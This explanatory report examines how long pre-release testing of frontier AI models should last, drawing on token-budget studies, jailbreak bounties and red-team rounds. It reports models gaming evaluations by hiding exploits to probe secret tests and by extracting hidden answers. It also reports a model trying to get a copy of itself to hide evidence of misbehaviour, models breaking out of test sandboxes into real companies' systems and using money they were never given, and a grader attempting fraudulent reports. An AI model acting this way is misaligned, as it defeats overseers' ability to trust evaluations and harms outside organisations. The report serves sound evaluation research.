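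Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. Across hacking and software tasks, UK AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task grew with the time a human would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. Doubling the human time multiplies the minimum by 1.6 to 2. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks agents can complete, measured in human time, was doubling every 4.7 months. If both patterns hold, a budget that is just sufficient today will have to grow by 60–100% over the next five months to stay sufficient. A fixed token budget would therefore go out of date quickly, and so would a fixed number of days if access to computing stayed the same.

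### Gains from better tools and training

Before large token budgets became common, researchers were more interested in what people could add to a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of "post-training enhancement": tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It compares them by how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* and given the enhancement matches a model trained with compute *C′* without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

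Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. One small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3, which had used an estimated 20 times as much training compute, on several benchmarks. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These estimates are dated because they come from models far weaker than today's. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own, and they took each gain from a benchmark where the technique was meant to help. Their proposal for a safety buffer has aged better. The buffer means applying protections at a lower measured capability than the level thought dangerous, to allow for improvements that nobody has found yet. It lets testing end sooner, but it also restricts some models that would have been safe.

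METR's 2024 experiment measured such gains directly on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. GPT-4 solved about 5% of them straight from its initial training and about 30% after OpenAI's further training, an improvement similar to moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools, reworked prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The agents' performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, a hundredth of the number UK AISI later allowed.

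Outside testers may add little to a model's measured capability once its developer has tuned it well. METR drew this conclusion tentatively and still expected substantial further gains to be possible. Its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where developers may have done less tuning.

A later comparison supports the same conclusion. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 using Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and compared the results with those from its own default scaffolds. Neither agent appeared to outperform METR's scaffolds.

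Extra chances to answer have made a bigger difference. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions raised scores by between 6 points, on FrontierMath, and 17 points, on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. An attacker writing an exploit gets this kind of feedback automatically, because the exploit either works or fails. Someone asking for advice on an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may not learn for weeks whether the advice was right.

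None of these newer studies converts its results into training compute, so they don't update the earlier figures of 5 and 20. They suggest that a competent standard scaffold elicits much of the available capability in recent coding agents. That makes elicitation quicker than in 2023, except for models that the standard scaffold doesn't suit.

### Computing can run in parallel, but people have to take turns

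Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and wants ten attempts at each, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. That makes 2,000 attempts and up to 100 billion tokens. If the developer's rate limit is 10 million tokens a minute, the testing could take up to about seven days. Doubling the budget to 100 million tokens per attempt would raise that to about 14 days.

The evaluator could ask for the extra week or ask the developer for a higher rate limit, because computing access can replace calendar time for this kind of work. Doubling the limit would bring the larger test back to seven days, and a tenfold increase would cut the original test to under 17 hours.

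Cost is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, because many attempts end before they use up their token budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At that average, the 2,000 attempts would cost around $20,000.

No matter how high the rate limit is, a test takes at least as long as its longest attempt, because an agent has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next. Evaluators could shorten the test by replacing each long attempt with ten short ones run in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues tried this while keeping the total number of tokens the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average barely changed, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

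Expert work is even less flexible. METR's 2024 test of o1-preview is an old but unusually well-documented example. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and tested until 9 September. In METR's basic agent software, the new models struggled with tools and responded badly to feedback. They did worse than models already on the market, although their plans and advice seemed better.

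METR then adapted the agent to the new models. It had them advise other models and had the agent choose among several options at each step. Performance rose to about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The changes tailored to o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR could hardly have prepared them before seeing how o1-preview behaved.

Even after these repairs, only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model, so METR could not confidently say how capable the model was. More computing would have helped in places, since a slow connection made one of the comparisons imprecise. But someone still had to read the latest failures to work out which repair to try next.

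A model's score can level off as its token budget grows even when evaluators have done little elicitation. METR spent roughly one workday eliciting each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, with budgets of 2 million or 8 million tokens per attempt. It expected all but one to gain little from more tokens, but warned that other agent software might get much more out of the models. An evaluator who looked only at how scores changed with tokens could have concluded after a day that the elicitation was finished.

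AI can do some of the reading, as it did when METR tested GPT-5. The AI review caught cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. People still need to make sure that the AI review checks for the right things.

Evaluators have also shifted some work to before the testing period begins. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute explains that it committed early to automated tests partly because it often had only a short time with each new model. However, automated tests mostly find what their designers thought to look for.

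### Where more effort stops helping

More testing effort sometimes adds nothing, at least with the methods available. All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Those attempts still had tokens left, so a larger budget would mostly have produced more repetition.

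To turn this into a practical rule, UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the amounts of computing beyond which more would not let a model complete harder tasks. It also hopes to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Software that ends hopeless runs early could cut costs further.

Testing effort is also wasted when the tasks are too easy. UK AISI's short hacking tasks include six that would take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When UK AISI removed the cap, success rates got so high that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. It therefore keeps the low cap for comparing models over time, although it knows the cap understates what the models can do.

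The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens also calls for some caution, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when UK AISI described it earlier in 2026. Unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. Another month of testing on the same tasks would not show whether the estimate is right, but harder tasks might.

Cheating is a worse problem, because it can make the score meaningless. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

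METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It calculated the horizon in two other ways as well:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Each way of handling cheating has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

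Time horizons are imprecise even without cheating. METR (2026) stressed this in January, when it gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. That interval is proportionally wider than the first one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary error bars therefore conceal the problem here, because they show how much the result might change with a different sample of tasks, but not how much it depends on the decision about cheating. Running the same tasks another thousand times would make each of the three estimates more stable but would not help readers choose between them.

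More time could still have helped if METR had spent it differently. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so testers could rewrite the instructions, close the loopholes and run the tasks again. This work is slow and must be done one round at a time, and a capable model may find new loopholes in each round.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, placed the model below the lower "High" threshold too. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions.

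Models are also harder to evaluate when they can recognise tests. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model shows much less of it, evaluators will have to work out whether the model behaves better or has learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks conventional testing before deployment cannot settle this, however testers run it, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

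## How long it takes to break a model's safeguards

People who test a model's safeguards usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. In the cases with published times, UK AISI's experts took between ten minutes and a little over seven hours to find one. Large groups of outside volunteers have taken days, or have found none in two months. Skilled testers can therefore often find a first universal jailbreak in a short testing period, but finding it reveals little about how many others remain.

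### How a bug bounty works

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to attack its product and pays those who succeed. Software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws, and AI developers have adopted them to find jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a typical example, covered a single product, ChatGPT agent, and ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten with one prompt from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Entrants had to apply or be invited, OpenAI vetted them, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found. The announcement gave a start date but no end date.

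How to interpret the results depends largely on what counts as a valid finding. When Anthropic ran a bounty that counted only universal jailbreaks, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. The argument for the strict standard is that serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to put in far more effort and would get worse work from the model. This argument is persuasive for long projects, but less so for someone who is missing a single piece of information. OpenAI's bounties partly account for this by offering smaller awards for partial wins.

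A contracted red team is a group that the developer hires to attack the system for an agreed period. It is normally paid even if it finds nothing, and it usually sees more of the system than a bounty hunter does. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used four private organisations, which had access from 3 June 2026 and tested for over a month. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. OpenAI also prefers teams that have worked on earlier launches, because they already know its policies.

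A bounty can bring in hundreds of people with different ideas, but any of them may give up after an hour. The number of days it runs is therefore a poor measure of how much work went into it, as two tests at Anthropic illustrate.

### Anthropic's two tests of one defence

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check what users send to a model and what the model sends back. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

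Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard in a closed bounty. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden queries, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic redesigned it. The new version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

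A seven-day public test began on 3 February 2025. Participants had to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic doesn't give more exact dates. It judged a second participant's technique borderline universal, because the participant had to feed in parts of the last answer and change the technique substantially for some other questions. The other two got all the answers without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

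The public test lasted about an eighth as long as the closed bounty but involved more work. Anthropic counts 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours. Participants spent around 530 hours a day on it, compared with about 50 in the closed bounty. More than 339 people may have tried, because in Anthropic's chart that is also the number who passed the first question.

It would be easy to conclude that the redesign had weakened the defence, but the numbers are too small for that. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as they did in the public test. The chance that a search of 3,000 hours finds none is then

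$$e^{-3000/3700} \approx 0.44$$

So the two results could easily have come from equally strong defences. The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and participants, which weakens the comparison further.

I would not read much into the five quiet days either.

The cash prizes for this test were announced on 5 February, two days after it began, so some of the most determined people may have started late. Two features of the test made the attackers' task easier than it would be in real life. Attackers learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

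The grader made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. Most of the people affected tried again, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two participants who had stopped one level short.

Even with these reservations, the dates are relevant to deciding how long a test should last. A test lasting one working week would have ended with the safeguards unbroken, but they were broken within the next two days.

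### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties since July 2025. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's two tests. A dash means the programme's announcement gives no result.

| Programme | Testing period | Kind of limit | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, closed bounty | Two months | Time-boxed, on a prototype | 0 |
| Anthropic, public test | 3–10 February 2025 | Time-boxed | 1, plus 1 borderline |
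| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | No end date announced, began after release | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | No end date announced, began after release | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Time-boxed | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later models | Announced 9 July 2026 | Standing | – |

The two bounties of 2025 came too late to influence the decision to release. OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent when it invited applications, and testing started twelve days later. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), testing began 40 days after the model's public launch. Such a bounty can still shorten the time a weakness stays open. It also lets people attack the product the public uses, which avoids the problems outside evaluators have had with early checkpoints and unfinished safeguards.

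OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the challenge from ten questions to five and kept the top reward at $25,000. Applications opened on 23 April 2026. NeuronFeed reports that they closed on 22 June and that testing ran for three months, until 27 July. Someone who applied on the last day would have had at most five weeks for testing.

OpenAI had also hired experts to attack GPT-5.5's biology safeguards before launch. According to OpenAI's system card, they could make the model itself fail with sustained effort, but a separate classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks. In the final configuration, the combined safeguards blocked every serious biology jailbreak the experts had found and OpenAI had verified. The bounty then tested whether different people, with more time, could find a jailbreak the experts had missed.

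In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme ongoing. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward to $50,000, opened rolling applications and brought GPT-5.6 into scope. The higher reward might mean that nobody had won the old one, or that OpenAI wanted more skilled entrants. The announcement doesn't settle which, and participants aren't allowed to discuss their findings.

The standing bounty programme does not cover each model indefinitely. After 27 July, it covered only GPT-5.6 and no longer GPT-5.5. If people can still use an older model when its bounty ends, attackers can keep trying to break its safeguards after paid researchers have moved on.

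### Expert hours per universal jailbreak

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to defeat them. The table gives its published figures, including some reported by other organisations.

| System | Forbidden requests | Time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
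| Unnamed model in a 2025 talk | Biology | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI |

The first two rows come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The specialists found and applied an attack that was already public for the earlier model, but had to develop a new one for the later model, and the whole effort took about 40 times as long. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and with these jailbreaks the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

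The fortyfold increase is real progress, but it doesn't hold across the whole industry. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the newest models from different companies took his team at UK AISI between 30 minutes and five hours to break. Protection also varied across subjects within a single model, because companies had concentrated on biology. He credited the gains to deliberate investment rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will need less safeguard testing.

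Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". It depends partly on the specialists doing the testing, who get better with practice, so seven hours in 2025 may indicate a stronger defence than seven hours would have in 2023. They also get help that criminals don't. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, the company supplied prototypes, internal policies, versions of the model with guardrails removed and the reasoning of the monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. An equally skilled outsider without this help would presumably need longer, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

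Automation may soon make expert hours a less useful measure of the effort needed to break safeguards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the time needed for the next attack may depend more on computing power and access than on a specialist's persistence.

UK AISI's cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, well within even the shortest testing windows of recent years. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. UK AISI could not verify the final fix.

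### Repairing the safeguards and attacking again

OpenAI and UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and UK AISI attacked it again. In every round, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks that appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected more testing to find similar ones.

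OpenAI had meanwhile used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running a thousand Nvidia A100 chips for about a month. With blocking switched off, the best attack from these searches let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 83.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without any jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's changes. Yet human specialists were still finding other attacks within hours, evidently by trying ideas that the automated searches had missed.

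OpenAI could not have launched the model in July under a rule that required testing to continue until UK AISI failed to find a jailbreak, but it could have under a rule that required it to address every reported jailbreak. OpenAI's standard is closer to the second rule. The company thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model, and it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

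That aim could become a stopping rule, such as "no universal jailbreak in a given number of expert hours". The required testing would then grow as safeguards improved. Ten specialists each working 40 hours a week could check a 100-hour standard within two days, but a 1,000-hour standard would take them two and a half weeks. A large crowd of volunteers could complete the hours faster, as in Anthropic's public test, but the average volunteer would probably find less in an hour than a UK AISI specialist.

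The results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were better. OpenAI reported that four private red teams found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious finding. On a fixed set of jailbreak tests covering the most severe biology requests, Astra resisted 98.2% of attempts, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fixed set doesn't measure resistance to new attacks, and OpenAI's own searches found additional jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing after release.

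The two launches are hard to compare because their criteria differed. To qualify, a jailbreak of Astra had to get past OpenAI's policies and preserve the model's ability to do the work, which OpenAI measured with an exploit-writing benchmark. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack worked on multiple examples, then used longer tests to sort the results by importance. The absence of a qualifying jailbreak is good news about Astra, but it doesn't rule out jailbreaks that didn't meet the criteria.

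### Longer records from software security

Bounties for AI models are too new and too secretive to show what happens over several years, but software bounties have a longer history. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart and colleagues (2017) studied public programmes on HackerOne, the platform that later supported Anthropic's closed bounty, to see how researchers' discoveries and earnings changed as they kept working on the same programme.

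Each researcher's chance of finding another bug fell quickly, and higher rewards for later bugs did not make up for it. Researchers so had good reason to move to new bug bounty programmes, where easy bugs were still available. A programme could keep producing discoveries by attracting new people, who brought different skills and noticed different things.

This probably carries over to jailbreaks fairly well, since the same kinds of people search for them. It suggests that extending a bounty from one month to six will achieve little if the same twenty people remain enrolled. The rolling applications, higher reward and new model to attack in OpenAI's standing programme should help, but its vetting and secrecy keep the crowd small and stop participants from learning from each other.

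Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured automated search by fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. Across almost 300 open-source programs, they found that twice as many machines would find the same known bugs in half the time. Finding more new bugs in the same time took far more computing power, because each additional bug multiplied the amount needed. For example, if every new bug requires twice as many machines, ten more bugs require 1,024 times as many.

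The pattern resembles UK AISI's capability results, where each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. But a fuzzer searches largely at random, whereas a human specialist learns from each failed attempt and can change approach completely. The exponential growth in effort is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's automated searches than to its human red teams, though the automated searches also adapt more than the study's fuzzers did.

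A slowdown in finding new flaws is less reassuring for a model's safeguards than for ordinary software. Fixing 95 of 100 bugs usually makes software much safer, but blocking 95 of 100 universal jailbreaks still leaves five ways to reach the same forbidden answers. Fixes for jailbreaks are also less final than software patches, which often remove the faulty code. UK AISI, for example, expected to find close relatives of the jailbreaks that OpenAI had just blocked.

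### What a week, a month or a standing programme would catch

Only Anthropic's two tests have both known lengths and published results. All four full clearances in the public test came after day five, so a five-day test would have recorded none of them. The seven-day test recorded 100% of the known clearances only because it ended there. If a fifth person would have succeeded on day ten, one week was long enough to record only 80%. In the closed bounty, the count would have been zero after a week, a month or two months.

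UK AISI's results support short testing windows more clearly. Its specialists would have found the first universal jailbreak in every model in the table within a one-week test, assuming their tools and access were ready on the first day. That assumption matters because UK AISI spent part of its time on Fable 5 adapting its methods to the new model.

A month-long test leaves time to repair the system and attack it again. For GPT-5.6, attacking the repaired system produced some of the most useful information, because the new safeguards also broke, often within hours. A one-week test could easily have ended after the first repair, with the developer overestimating how much the fixes had achieved.

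Nobody can yet calculate the share of safeguard breaks that only a standing programme would catch. OpenAI could provide the first useful estimate by publishing the date of each valid submission to its three-month bounty for GPT-5.5 and the hours spent on it, without revealing any techniques. If most valid submissions arrived in the first week, a short bounty before release would capture much of the benefit, but if they kept arriving in the third month, even a long testing period before release would miss many of them.

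## What has been found only after release

Nobody appears to have published a count of the capabilities discovered only after a model's release. The evidence is individual cases, and most of the well-documented ones concern bad behaviour rather than new abilities. In most of these, testers didn't have the right test, didn't ask the right question, or hadn't checked records they already held, so more days of the same testing would have changed little. Real use inside companies is a better argument for longer testing periods, because it has exposed failures that prepared tests missed.

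### What a count would need

A count of late discoveries would start from a list of things that were true of a model at release but that nobody learned until later. Each item would need a discovery date. A discovery made two weeks after release supports a longer testing window, but one made two years after gives little support because no developer would wait that long.

Each entry would also need proof that the model already had the ability when it was released, because developers keep updating their models and other people add tools or train them further. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that both kinds of change can make a model dangerous after it has passed its tests. The cleanest proof would come from trying the new method on the exact version the developer released, if anyone can still get it.

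Finally, a count would need a record of what the testers tried before release. More time might have helped if they looked for the ability and failed to find it, but not if they never looked, because they would have spent the extra days on something else. Failures by AI agents require still more information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. The developer holds most of this information.

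Even a complete list of late discoveries would not show what share of a model's capabilities testers missed, because calculating that share requires knowing how many capabilities the model has. The Centre for Future Generations compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

The closest thing to a count of problems found after release is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It doesn't separate cases found before release from those found after, and most were probably found before. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them, so the company knew about those by the time it published the cards. METR found another 18 while testing models that companies had shared with it. The last five came from an OpenAI blog post and from companies that asked to remain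 anonymous. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

The known discoveries after release are of four kinds: abilities that a new prompt or tool brings out, behaviour that appears in long conversations or across a very large number of them, failures of models working as agents, and results that a company knew about but had not published.

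### New prompts and new questions

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022 researchers showed that large language models solve many more arithmetic and logic problems when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak uses the delay as an example of how little developers know about a model when they finish it. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further in the meantime, and some of the improvement may have come from that.

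Testers may have lacked time rather than an idea, even though two years is far longer than any testing window on record. In *The Uneven AI Frontier*, Mayne recalls experimenting early on with prompts that encouraged a model to break problems down, but not exploring them further because there was so much else to look into. If that is typical, some people had the idea long before anyone had the hours to pursue it. An extra month might have gone into these prompts or into other experiments.

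Users can also supply ideas for what to test. Matuschak quotes Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. During training, OpenAI found to its surprise that the model could speak Italian and write Python. It learned only from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that some abilities are discovered only when a million people have the model. A tester who knew about the Python could have checked for JavaScript in a minute. The million users helped because they tried so many different things.

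A more recent case from mathematics concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog *What's new*, explains that such a map can be reversed near any point where a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map.

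On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, three to seven weeks earlier.

Alpöge works at Anthropic as well as at Harvard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, so the company could in principle have put the question to the model before release. But somebody had to think of the question first, and the announcement credits another person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting it.

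Another month of ordinary mathematics benchmarks would not have produced the counterexample, because those benchmarks use problems with known answers. Testing the model on open problems might have produced it. A developer could give each new model several hundred open problems whose solutions a computer can check, and run them all in parallel. That would take a lot of computing but little calendar time. It would also show how often the model fails at such problems, which can't be learned from a single announced success.

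### Behaviour across many conversations

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was discovered only after release, and it is unusually well documented because OpenAI later explained what it had tested.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to the company. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

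The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its in-house experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

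Because sycophancy is a fault that gets good ratings from users, another month of the same user trial would probably just have confirmed more precisely that people liked the model.

The sycophancy in GPT‑4o was common enough to notice without a huge number of users, and a handful of experts had doubts before launch. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which it then set about adding, and no rule that gave the experts' doubts enough weight. The number of users matters more for rare failures. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. If one conversation in a million goes badly, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of including a bad one, while 500 million conversations would include about 500.

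The case does offer an argument for open-ended evaluation. If testing had to continue until someone had explained every vague suspicion, the launch would have been delayed. OpenAI has since promised a similar rule, under which qualitative concerns can block a launch even when user trials look good.

Some faults surface soon after release. The Centre for Future Generations points out that people got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite thorough testing, and takes this as evidence that dangerous capabilities may emerge only after deployment. But the example supports longer testing less than it seems to, because a large crowd gets through many hours of work quickly, as in Anthropic's public jailbreak test. Recruiting more testers could therefore replace much of the waiting.

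Users also miss some faults. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes having AI models review millions of conversations. Those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. Some of the faults appeared to be imperceptible to human users, so even a very large number of users would not have reported them.

### Agents and unread records

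In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic started searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations on three occasions.

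In the tests, a model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

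The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day once it started looking. Reading all the records would have taken one person about 35 working years at half an hour per run, so the company relied on AI to search them. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

The quick search missed a fourth incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic came across runs that the search had left out. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic already had the record of the break-in when it released the model on 5 February, after Apollo Research's inconclusive tests. Another week of tests would have produced more records, but nobody had checked the existing ones for this problem.

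Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad.

OpenAI has had similar delays. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 incidents by 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed money to complete a test task and paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. The model questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and did not notice the incident until September.

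| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6–8 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3–4 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol family model uses a stranger's wallet | 26 June 2026 | September 2026 | About 2–3 months |
| OpenAI grading model tries to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October 2026 | By 16 October 2026 | At most 10 days |

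The delays get shorter down the table, and monitoring has improved. Forlini reports that OpenAI now monitors all its training and evaluation runs for misalignment. But part of the trend comes from the list's cutoff date. An incident from early October can appear on a mid-October list only if the company found it within days, so any October incidents that take six months to find are still missing.

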